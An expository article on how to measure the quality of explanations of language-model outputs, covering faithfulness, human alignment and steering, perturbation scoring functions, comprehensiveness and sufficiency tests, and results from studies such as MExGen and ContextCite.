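# How to Measure the Quality of Explanations of Text-Generating Models

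## Explanations of generated text and three ways to judge them

A language model continues the text it is given. An explanation method identifies what produced a particular continuation: words in the prompt, reasons the model can state, or components inside the network. An engineer whose model has put a false fact into a summary needs to know whether the fact came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher studying a harmful answer needs to know which part of the prompt triggered it. If the explanation is wrong, both will try to fix the wrong thing.

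Researchers try to measure the quality of an explanation in three ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Human alignment is how well the explanation agrees with human judgement. Steering effectiveness is how far acting on the explanation moves the output in the intended direction, and with what side effects. An explanation method can do well on one measure and badly on the others.

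### Why generated text is hard to explain

Most language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a special character. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the generated tokens, the probability of the whole output is

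$$P(\text{output} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens generated before it. Suppose a model has to translate "The dog is black" into French. If it gives "Le" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "chien" a probability of 0.9 after "Le", then "Le chien" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

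A classifier is much easier to explain than a text generator because there is only one output to explain. A spam filter, for example, reads a message and returns the probability that it is spam. Deleting a word raises or lowers that probability, and the size of the change is a natural score for that word.

The question "Why did the model write this?" may have hundreds of answers. One approach, set out in *Usable XAI* (2024), treats generation as a series of small classifications and explains each output word separately. A ten-word prompt and a fifty-word answer then yield 500 scores, which someone has to add up or average into one score per prompt word. However, scores for different output words do not share a scale. Function words such as "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than the nouns and verbs that carry the meaning, so a plain sum mixes unlike quantities. According to *TextGenSHAP*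 (2023), earlier work often avoided this problem by explaining only the first generated token. That may be enough for a yes-or-no question, but it explains almost nothing about a summary that begins with "The".

The same answer can also be worded in different ways, such as "Austin", "It's Austin" and "The capital is Austin, Texas". A method that tracks the probability of the exact original tokens treats a switch between these wordings as a real change. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) makes this a main criticism of token-level attribution and compares the meanings of whole responses instead. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) names text output and long text input as the two obstacles to applying explanation methods for classifiers to generators.

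The deepest difference is that every generated token is first an output and then an input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this with the French sentence "Le chien est noir". When the model is about to produce "noir", its input contains both the English prompt and its own "Le chien est". Those three French words help a great deal in predicting the next word, so a method that gives them high scores is correct. But someone who asks where the meaning of "noir" came from is looking for the English word "black". The same method gives either answer, depending on whether the model's own words are allowed to receive a score.

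Nguyen measured how much this matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which follows the output score along a path from a blank input to the real one and credits each token with its part of the change. On average, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%, and formatting markers 36%. A reader who took these shares as a measure of the prompt's influence would conclude that the question hardly mattered.

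Nguyen calls that reading the self-attribution fallacy. Discarding the scores on the generated tokens afterwards does not fix it. When Nguyen held those tokens fixed and recomputed the scores, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. Its rank correlation with the earlier ranking was only 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures come from one method on one small model with short answers, so the percentages may not carry over to an essay, but the ambiguity will.

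Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that most explanation methods are deterministic while generation often is not. A different random seed can produce a different next token, and with it a different explanation, even with the same prompt and model.

### Three kinds of explanation

A single prompt can illustrate the kinds of explanation in use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

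An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For this prompt, it might give "Dallas" 0.6, "capital" 0.3, "state" 0.1 and the other words 0 (the figures are invented). The scored parts can be tokens, as here, or phrases, sentences or whole documents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that attribution only divides one prediction among the input features, whereas explanation in general also includes examples, rules and counterfactual cases.

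A written explanation is an account in ordinary language, often from the same model. Asked why it answered "Austin", a model might write, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." It may also write out such steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps mention "Texas", which the attribution cannot score because the word is not in the prompt. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) observes that written explanations typically refer to concepts like this one rather than to particular tokens. But the model generates the explanation token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced "Austin". A model that had memorised the answer could write the same sentence.

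Explanations by internal features describe a model's computation using directions or components in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Researchers give each of these features a readable label. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement network with 30 million features that approximately reproduces the original model's activations. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, are another common tool.) The researchers labelled features by reading the passages in which each one became active, then traced how the active features influenced one another. For the Dallas prompt, they found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". They also found a parallel shortcut.

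All this described the replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate "Texas" step contributes to the answer, but the example is a hand-picked success. The researchers report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and describe their labels as very rough.

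### What each criterion measures

Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, and what counts as a match depends on the kind of explanation. A faithful attribution gives high scores to the units that influenced the output and low scores to the rest. For written explanations, *Walk the Talk?* defines faithfulness as the match between how strongly each concept in a question affects the model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention that concept. A labelled feature is faithful to the extent that its role in the original model matches its label.

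*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counter-example, and a growing number of papers were proving that particular methods were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to know instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

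Human alignment measures how well an explanation matches human judgment. Some studies ask annotators to mark the words that justify an answer, then count how many of those words the explanation method also picks. Others ask readers how sensible or convincing an explanation seems. An older name for human alignment is plausibility, and it is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI systems act on human values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility from utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. A reader may like an explanation and still decide no better with it.

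Steering effectiveness compares two outputs. Someone takes the explanation, changes what it identifies (by editing the highlighted words, say, or by weakening a feature), and generates again. Let g be a function that measures the property of interest, such as how positive a text sounds. If y is the original output and y′ the new one, the shift is

$$g(y') - g(y).$$

Random edits to a prompt also change the output, so a positive shift has to be larger than the shift that random edits of a similar size produce. Side effects matter too, since a more cheerful answer that no longer addresses the question is a poor result.

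Faithfulness and plausibility are the easiest of these criteria to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg show why that is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge bases a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An obviously silly explanation would do less harm because the judge would ignore it.

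A useful explanation can also be false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve. The highlights help users because they indicate whether the answer is correct, but they are false by construction and reveal nothing about how the model reached that answer.

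Another hypothetical example shows how the three criteria differ. A user types "Write a short story about an old dog..." and the model writes a sad story. Suppose the trailing dots are the real cause of the sadness. If a full stop replaces the dots, the model writes a cheerful story, but if the dots stay, the story is sad even when the subject is a young cat or a bicycle.

An attribution that puts nearly all its score on the dots is faithful, but most readers will find it odd. They would have marked "old" and "dog" as the important words, so the method would score badly on human alignment. Now suppose the model generates a convincing but false explanation: "I chose a sad ending because an old dog suggests loss." The user believes it and replaces "an old dog" with "a surprise birthday party", leaving the dots alone. The next story is cheerful, but only because the effect of the party outweighs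 that of the dots. The explanation was still wrong about the first story, yet a test that measured only the change in tone would have counted it as a success.

### Why the tests are indirect

The story about the dog stipulated the cause, but with a real model the cause is usually unknown. Test sets in machine learning normally come with correct answers, but nobody can write the correct answers for explanations by hand. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even the owner of a model, who can record every number in the computation that led to "Austin", has no agreed way to translate those billions of multiplications into a reason.

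The question of whether certain words influenced a text can lack a single right answer, because it depends on what the words are compared with. The words "an old dog" made a story much sadder when the comparison was a birthday party, but made no difference when it was a bicycle. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, including what it means for a word to be absent and what the real input is compared with. Different choices give different scores. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states the assumptions. That seems right for many disagreements, but a method that fails on its own assumptions is still flawed.

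Researchers therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use when they wrote relied on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method should not explain them differently. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so explanations should not change much between near-identical prompts. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. This third assumption underlies the comprehensiveness test, which removes the highest-scored words, and the sufficiency test, which keeps only those words.

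None of these assumptions is safe to rely on. A model that had memorised the state capital for every American city would give the same answers to prompts like the one about Dallas as a model that first worked out the state, so under the first assumption their reasoning would count as identical. The independence assumption fails whenever words act together, as in "not good".

Researchers can sometimes get closer to a known answer by building the test material themselves. Amara and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the challenges of explaining generated text, propose pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word, such as "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" and the same sentence with "strict". Linguists choose the word, so evaluators can say in advance which word should get a high score. But that expectation is based on language rather than on the model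 being explained. If the model's output doesn't depend on "loving", a faithful method will correctly give the word a low score and be wrongly penalized for it.

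## Turning a change in generated text into a number

Many attribution methods for text generators, and many tests of those methods, rely on perturbation, which means deliberately changing the prompt and observing how the output changes. For a spam filter, the change is the difference between two probabilities. Generated texts cannot be subtracted from each other, so a scoring function turns an output text, or its probability, into a single number.

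Leave-one-out, the simplest perturbation method, shows where the scoring function comes in. Let x be the full prompt, x₋ₛ the prompt without unit s, and S the scoring function. The attribution score of unit s is

$$S(x) - S(x_{-s}).$$

More elaborate methods delete several units at once and fit a statistical model to the results, but they also use only the values of S.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the process with a short passage about the singer Beyoncé and a question about where she was born. The model originally answers "She was born and raised in Houston", which scores 1.0. Removing the sentence that mentions Houston changes the answer to "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. Keeping only "Born in Houston" from that sentence changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4 even though it answers the question just as well. The scoring function determines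 whether losing the words "and raised" counts as a large difference or none.

### Keeping the answer or generating a new one

In a fixed-answer design, the model never writes a second answer. The evaluator gives it the altered prompt x′ followed by the original answer, and reads off the probability of each original token. The usual score is the mean log-probability per token:

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

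In the earlier translation example, "Le" had a probability of 0.8 and "chien" 0.9, which gives a mean log-probability of −0.164. Suppose removing "dog" from the prompt lowers these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.05. The mean falls to −1.676, so "dog" gets an attribution score of 1.51.

Dividing by T keeps long answers from dominating the result when researchers average over many prompts. It does not affect the ranking of the units for a single answer, because T stays the same whatever the evaluator deletes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prefer logarithms to raw probabilities because logarithms tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input, which suits attribution methods that add up the effects of separate units.

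This design can understate the damage from a deletion because the model receives its own original words as it goes along. In the answer "The capital is Austin, Texas", a deletion may remove all the evidence for "Austin", but once the evaluator has supplied that word, "Texas" remains easy to predict and keeps the average up. The score also falls when a deletion merely makes a different wording more likely.

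Fixed-answer scoring also requires the model's probabilities, but many commercial models return only text. A list of the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because a deletion can make the original tokens too unlikely to appear on it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not reliably obtain log-probabilities even for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, when they ran their tests.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute for the missing probabilities. It is a scorer that learns from a model's past outputs to tell real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then uses the scorer's measure of fit to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen output sentence. They rightly describe the result as observational rather than causal, since a prompt sentence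 can fit an answer well without having influenced it.

Alternatively, in a regenerated-answer design, the model writes a new answer to the altered prompt, and the scoring function compares it with the original answer. This design requires no access to probabilities and measures a change that a user would see.

However, comparing the generated texts misses small effects. Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, a deletion that lowers the probability of "Austin" from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the answer unchanged, so the measured change is zero. The mean log-probability of this one-token answer would fall by 0.46. A slightly larger effect may change the first word, and the whole answer can then change with it.

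With random decoding, two answers to the same prompt often differ, so the scoring function can measure a change that no deletion caused. An evaluator can estimate this background variation by generating several answers to the original prompt and comparing them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided the problem by using greedy decoding throughout, so their results do not show how well the scores work on randomly sampled text.

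### Ways to compare two answers

Embedding similarity is the simplest of the common text comparisons. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Two answers get a similarity score of 1 if their vectors point in the same direction. Because one vector represents a whole answer, the topic tends to affect the score more than the details do. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so they can get a high score despite making opposite claims.

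BERTScore compares the original and new answers token by token. A language model gives every token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other answer. The average similarity for the tokens of the new answer is the precision, P, and the average for the tokens of the original is the recall, R. The final score is 2PR/(P + R). Synonyms have similar vectors, so many paraphrases still score high. But adding "not" to a fifty-word answer also barely changes the score, because it is only one token. If the new answer repeats the original and then continues, the extra tokens lower the precision.

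BARTScore uses a second language model to calculate how easy the original answer is to predict from the new one. The formula is the mean log-probability given above, with the new answer in place of the prompt and the second model in place of the one under study. Because the calculation runs only in this direction, a new answer that repeats the original and adds a false claim may score only slightly lower than an exact copy. An accurate paraphrase can score much lower if the second model assigns a low probability to the original's wording.

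An entailment score comes from a model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. "She was born and raised in Houston" implies "She was born in Houston", but not the reverse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore run the model in both directions, take the geometric mean of the two probabilities and convert it to log-odds. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean would be 0.6 and the score would be log(0.6/(1 − 0.6)), or about 0.41.

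Developers train entailment models on pairs that include contradictions, so these models should handle negation better than the similarity scores do. But a low entailment probability can mean either that the new answer contradicts the original or that it is about something else. These weaknesses follow from how the scores work, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test negation or paraphrase separately in their experiments.

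### How much the choice of score matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared scoring functions in their work on MExGen, a framework that scores sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. They needed models that provide probabilities, so they used two small, older ones. DistilBART (306 million parameters) summarised 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset.

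For every example, the researchers calculated attributions with six scoring functions: log-probability, the four text comparisons above, and SUMM, which is closely related to BARTScore and based on the SHAP software library. They measured the rank correlation between each pair of attributions. The table shows how closely the rankings from the five text-only functions matched the ranking from log-probability. Both columns use C-LIME, an attribution method that deletes units in small groups and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

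| Text-only scoring function | Rank correlation with log-probability, DistilBART on XSUM | Rank correlation with log-probability, Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |

These figures are low for attributions that share a model, an output and an attribution algorithm. Krishna and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between different attribution methods, so changing the scoring function may alter attributions about as much as changing the method does, although the tasks differed.

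The text-only functions agreed much better with one another. On XSUM, the correlation was 0.91 between BERTScore and embedding similarity, and 0.95 between BARTScore and SUMM. Some of this agreement probably arises because all five functions compare the same regenerated answers, so they are affected by the same chance changes in wording. The gap between log-probability and the others therefore reflects both the formula and the decision to generate a new answer.

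### The advantage of matching the evaluator

An attribution method uses a scoring function to decide which units matter, and an evaluator uses one to measure how much the generated text changes when those units are removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested what happens when the two functions differ. They computed attributions with each of the six functions, removed the highest-ranked units until about 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured the resulting change with each of log-probability, BERTScore and SUMM.

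Attributions generally scored best when the evaluator used the function that had produced them. In an earlier run on 100 XSUM articles, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reported this advantage with log-probability and BARTScore as evaluators, but not with BERTScore.

Part of this advantage for leave-one-out follows from how it assigns scores: it gives the highest score to the unit whose removal lowers S the most. If the evaluator then removes only the unit each method scored highest and measures the fall in S, no other method can beat it.

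Suppose that deleting sentence A makes the model reword its answer thoroughly without changing the meaning, while deleting sentence B only adds a "not" to the answer. BERTScore may rank A first because the wording changed more, and an entailment score may rank B first because the meaning changed more. Each attribution will score higher than the other when evaluated with the scoring function used to produce it, so that higher score doesn't show that it describes the model better in general.

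Log-probability transferred best. Attributions built with it did well under all three evaluators, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever probabilities are available. It did well even though its rankings correlated poorly with the others, probably because the removal test depends only on the top-ranked units, whereas a rank correlation counts every unit in the prompt. Two attributions can therefore do similarly well on the test if they agree on the few most important phrases, even if they order the rest differently.

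Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that, among measures that need only text, BERTScore best approximates log-probability on XSUM, though embedding similarity is about as good. On SQuAD, the correlations lie between 0.37 and 0.39, too close to favour any of the five measures. Participants in MExGen's user study preferred attributions built with BERTScore even to those built with log-probability.

A method can therefore rank higher on a leaderboard of attribution methods because it uses the same scoring function as the evaluator. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with other attribution methods, they usually used the same function to compute MExGen's attributions and to evaluate them. They chose evaluators that also suited the other perturbation methods, so the comparison with those was reasonably fair. In some tests where the evaluator used log-probability, MExGen attributions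 computed with BERTScore beat a rival that also used log-probability, so a shared scoring function cannot explain every win.

The comparison with language models that ranked the parts of their own input is harder to interpret, because those rankings did not come from a scoring function. For IBM's Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, MExGen's lead over the model's own rankings was much larger when log-probability was used both to produce MExGen's rankings and to evaluate the results than when BARTScore was used for both.

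Scoring functions with different names may depend on the same model. In the MExGen experiments, BERTScore and the entailment score used the same DeBERTa model. BARTScore and SUMM both used DistilBART, which was also the model being explained for the XSUM summaries. A stricter test would judge each attribution with a scoring function whose formula and underlying model both differ from those used to produce the attribution.

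### An audit on a related task

Even an independent scoring function may be accurate on one dataset and useless on the next. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) audited eight automatic scorers, including word overlap, embedding similarity, BERTScore and several entailment models. Their main test used 1,610 human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence in a generated answer. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

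One standard entailment model had the highest AUROC of the eight, 0.904, on AttributedQA, a dataset of short claims. On LFQA, a dataset of long answers, its AUROC fell to 0.531, while BERTScore's rose from 0.692 to 0.909. Raising the entailment model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens did not help.

Long answers alone do not explain the failure, because the same entailment model again did best on HAGRID, a separate set of long answers, with 0.800. Ding and colleagues point out that HAGRID cites short quotations, while the evidence in LFQA runs to about 320 words, so long evidence remains a possible cause. Not every entailment-based scorer failed on LFQA. MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against documents, reached 0.852.

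When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average record on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, its AUROC was still on average 0.172 below that of the best available scorer. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to act as a judge, avoided the collapse on LFQA, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

In this audit, "attribution" means that a source supports an answer, whereas a faithful explanation has to establish that the source influenced the answer. For example, a model might answer "Austin" from memory while citing a document that also names Austin as the capital of Texas. The document fully supports the answer, but removing it might not change the answer.

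The AUROC figures therefore don't measure whether an explanation is faithful, and they aren't error rates for perturbation tests. Two versions of one answer usually resemble each other far more than an answer resembles a 320-word passage, so the same scorer could do better or worse on them. Ding and colleagues recommend checking candidate scorers against human labels from the dataset in question. For a perturbation test, the equivalent would be to have people mark which pairs differ in meaning in a sample of original and regenerated answers.

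## Faithfulness tests that remove or keep highlighted input

An evaluator can use a scoring function to test whether the units an attribution ranks highest influenced the answer. One test removes those units and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only those units and measures how much of the score remains.

### How the tests work

The evaluator starts with a prompt, the model's answer and an attribution, and sorts the units of the prompt by attribution score. The evaluator deletes the top unit and scores the output again, then goes back to the full prompt and does the same with the top two units, the top three, and so on up to a chosen limit. The evaluator then averages the change in score over many prompts for each number of deleted units, k. Finally, the evaluator repeats the whole procedure with random rankings, because deleting almost any text disturbs the output a little.

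Let A_k be the k highest-ranked units. Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when they are missing:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(k) = S(x) - S(x_{-A_k}).$$

For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps A_k and deletes everything else:

$$\text{loss under sufficiency}(k) = S(x) - S(x_{A_k}).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and a low loss. Papers often report the loss itself as "sufficiency", so readers have to check whether higher or lower scores are better.

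Suppose the evaluator keeps the original answer fixed and uses the mean log-probability of its tokens as the score. The table gives invented values for one prompt. The third column shows e raised to the power of each score, which is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

| Prompt given to the model | Mean log-probability | Typical token probability | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | −0.4 | 0.67 | |
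| Top unit removed | −1.9 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Only the top unit kept | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| One random unit removed | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Comprehensiveness is −0.4 − (−1.9) = 1.5. Without the top unit, the typical probability of an answer token drops from 0.67 to 0.15. Removing a random unit lowers the score by only 0.2, so most of the drop comes from losing this particular unit rather than from deletion itself. A real test would average many random draws, since a single draw may remove an important unit.

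The loss under sufficiency is −0.4 − (−0.7) = 0.3, so the top unit alone supports the answer almost as well as the whole prompt. This figure needs its own control, the score when the evaluator keeps only one random unit. If that score were also about −0.7, the low loss would be no evidence that the top unit matters more than the others. The model might have memorized the answer in training.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results even when both are calculated correctly. If two sentences in a passage both give Houston as Beyoncé's birthplace, deleting one changes little but keeping one is enough, so comprehensiveness and loss are both low at k = 1. The opposite can happen when an answer needs two facts. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which artist has worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album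 in 2011. One sentence in the supplied text links Steven Wilson to the band, and another gives the date of his album. Deleting either sentence may ruin the answer, but neither is enough alone, so comprehensiveness and loss can both be high.

### Perturbation curves and the MExGen comparison

Testing at a single value of k can overrate a method that finds one important unit but orders the rest badly. Plotting the fall in score against the share of the prompt removed gives a perturbation curve, and the area under the curve summarises it in one number. Suppose that, for each of two attributions, removing the top 20% of tokens lowers the score by 1.4. If removing the top 10% lowers it by 1.0 for the first attribution and 0.2 for the second, straight lines between the points give areas of 17 and 9. The first area is larger because that attribution ranked the influential text earlier.

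Deleting a thirty-token sentence usually does more damage than deleting a three-token phrase, but it also removes ten times as much of the prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rank units by attribution score per token. A thirty-token sentence with a score of 0.9 gets 0.03 per token, while a three-token phrase with a score of 0.3 gets 0.1, so they remove the phrase first. They remove units in this order until at least half the tokens are gone, convert the token counts to percentages and average the curves across prompts.

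They used these curves to compare three versions of MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library. All three versions split the input into sentences, phrases and words but score these units differently. The leave-one-out version removes one unit at a time, C-LIME removes up to three at a time, and L-SHAP measures the effect of removing a unit both alone and together with up to two of its near neighbours.

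PartitionSHAP divides the prompt into clusters of tokens and gives every token in a cluster the same score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues allowed it about as many model queries as C-LIME or L-SHAP, whichever used more. The table shows the area under each curve up to 20% of tokens, and a larger area is better.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
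| XSUM, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The areas are comparable only within a row, because the models, tasks and scoring functions differ between rows. DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large provided log-probabilities. The interface to Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, returned only text, so that model required the SUMM score instead. PartitionSHAP used the same scores as MExGen, so MExGen should not have the advantage of a matched scorer.

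C-LIME beats PartitionSHAP in every row, but its lead depends heavily on the model. The lead is 37% and 39% for DistilBART and only 7% and 3% for Flan-UL2. Leave-one-out, the simplest version of MExGen, does worse than PartitionSHAP in both Flan-UL2 rows.

On SQuAD, the margins are narrower still. C-LIME leads PartitionSHAP by 1.8 points, or 3%, while L-SHAP and leave-one-out lead it by 0.5 points, or less than 1%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested 200 SQuAD questions and the first 100 articles from each news dataset, and give no error estimates for the areas. A lead of half a point on 200 questions could easily be noise. SQuAD may also be a poor dataset for distinguishing between methods, because its answers are usually in one short span of a short passage, where any competent method should find the words that matter.

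The 20% limit also affects the result. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' curves, C-LIME stays above PartitionSHAP up to at least the top 10% of tokens, but the curves cross further along, so a larger limit could shrink C-LIME's lead. The researchers reasonably care most about the first few units, since those are what a user would look at, but the whole curve is more useful to a reader who wants a full ranking of the prompt's units.

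PartitionSHAP chooses its own clusters, so its lower scores may come partly from awkward clusters. A comparison with CaptumLIME, an adaptation of the older LIME method for generated text, avoids this problem because Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave it the same sentences and phrases as MExGen and the same log-probability score. C-LIME's curve was still higher for DistilBART on XSUM, the only setting where they could run both. Much of the difference probably arises because LIME often deletes a large part of the prompt at once, whereas C-LIME stays close to the original.

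### Predicting the effect of random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues study context attribution, which traces a generated statement back to the documents or articles supplied with a question. They use two measures that later work has adopted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both as the existing ways to evaluate context attribution methods.

Their top-k log-probability drop is the same as comprehensiveness, except that it uses the total log-probability of the statement, while the example above used the mean per token. If removing the top sentence lowers the mean by 1.5 in a ten-token statement, the top-1 drop is 15. Long statements therefore count for more when researchers average the results.

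The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests every attribution score at once. The evaluator removes random sets of sentences and records the probability of the original statement each time. For each random set, the evaluator also adds up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain, which gives the attribution's prediction of how well the statement will survive. If v is a list with 1 for each sentence kept and 0 for each sentence removed, and aᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i, the prediction is

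$$\hat{f}(v) = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities f(v):

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat{f}(v_1), \ldots, \hat{f}(v_m)\}\big).$$

An invented example shows why a high LDS is harder to achieve than a large top-k drop. A context has three sentences, A, B and C. Method 1 scores them 3, 2 and 1.5, and method 2 scores them 10, 2 and 1.5. Both methods rank the sentences in the same order, so their top-k drops are identical for every k. The evaluator then tries four random sets.

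| Sentences kept | Actual log-probability | Prediction, method 1 | Prediction, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A | −5.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| B and C | −4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A and C | −3.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

Method 1 puts the four sets in the correct order and gets an LDS of 1. Method 2 overestimates the importance of A, so it wrongly predicts that A alone will preserve the statement better than B and C together, and it gets an LDS of 0.8. To get a high LDS, a method has to get the relative sizes of its scores right as well as their order. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) states this requirement in terms of sums: removing the set of sentences with the higher total score should have the larger effect.

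Testing with random sets also covers sentences far down the ranking. Each sentence in a hundred-sentence article will be missing from about half of the random sets, whereas a top-5 test covers only five sentences.

Sometimes no list of scores can achieve a perfect LDS. Suppose A and B state the same important fact, while C adds a minor one. Either A or B alone preserves the statement better than C alone, so both need higher scores than C. But once A is present, B adds nothing and C adds a little, so C would also need a higher score than B. A low LDS can therefore mean that the attribution is poor, or that the model combines its evidence in a way that adding scores cannot describe.

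ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits its attribution scores directly to the effects of random removals. In each trial, it keeps or drops each input sentence at random, computes the probability p of the original statement and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. After a few dozen trials, it uses LASSO to fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present. LASSO sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

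This works with few trials because most statements depend on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and they usually found only a few such sentences, even in long contexts. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had about the same effect as removing each one separately and adding the results.

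The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a whole Wikipedia article, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles to summarize. The experiment compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, the models' attention weights, the size of the gradients, and the semantic similarity between each sentence and the statement.

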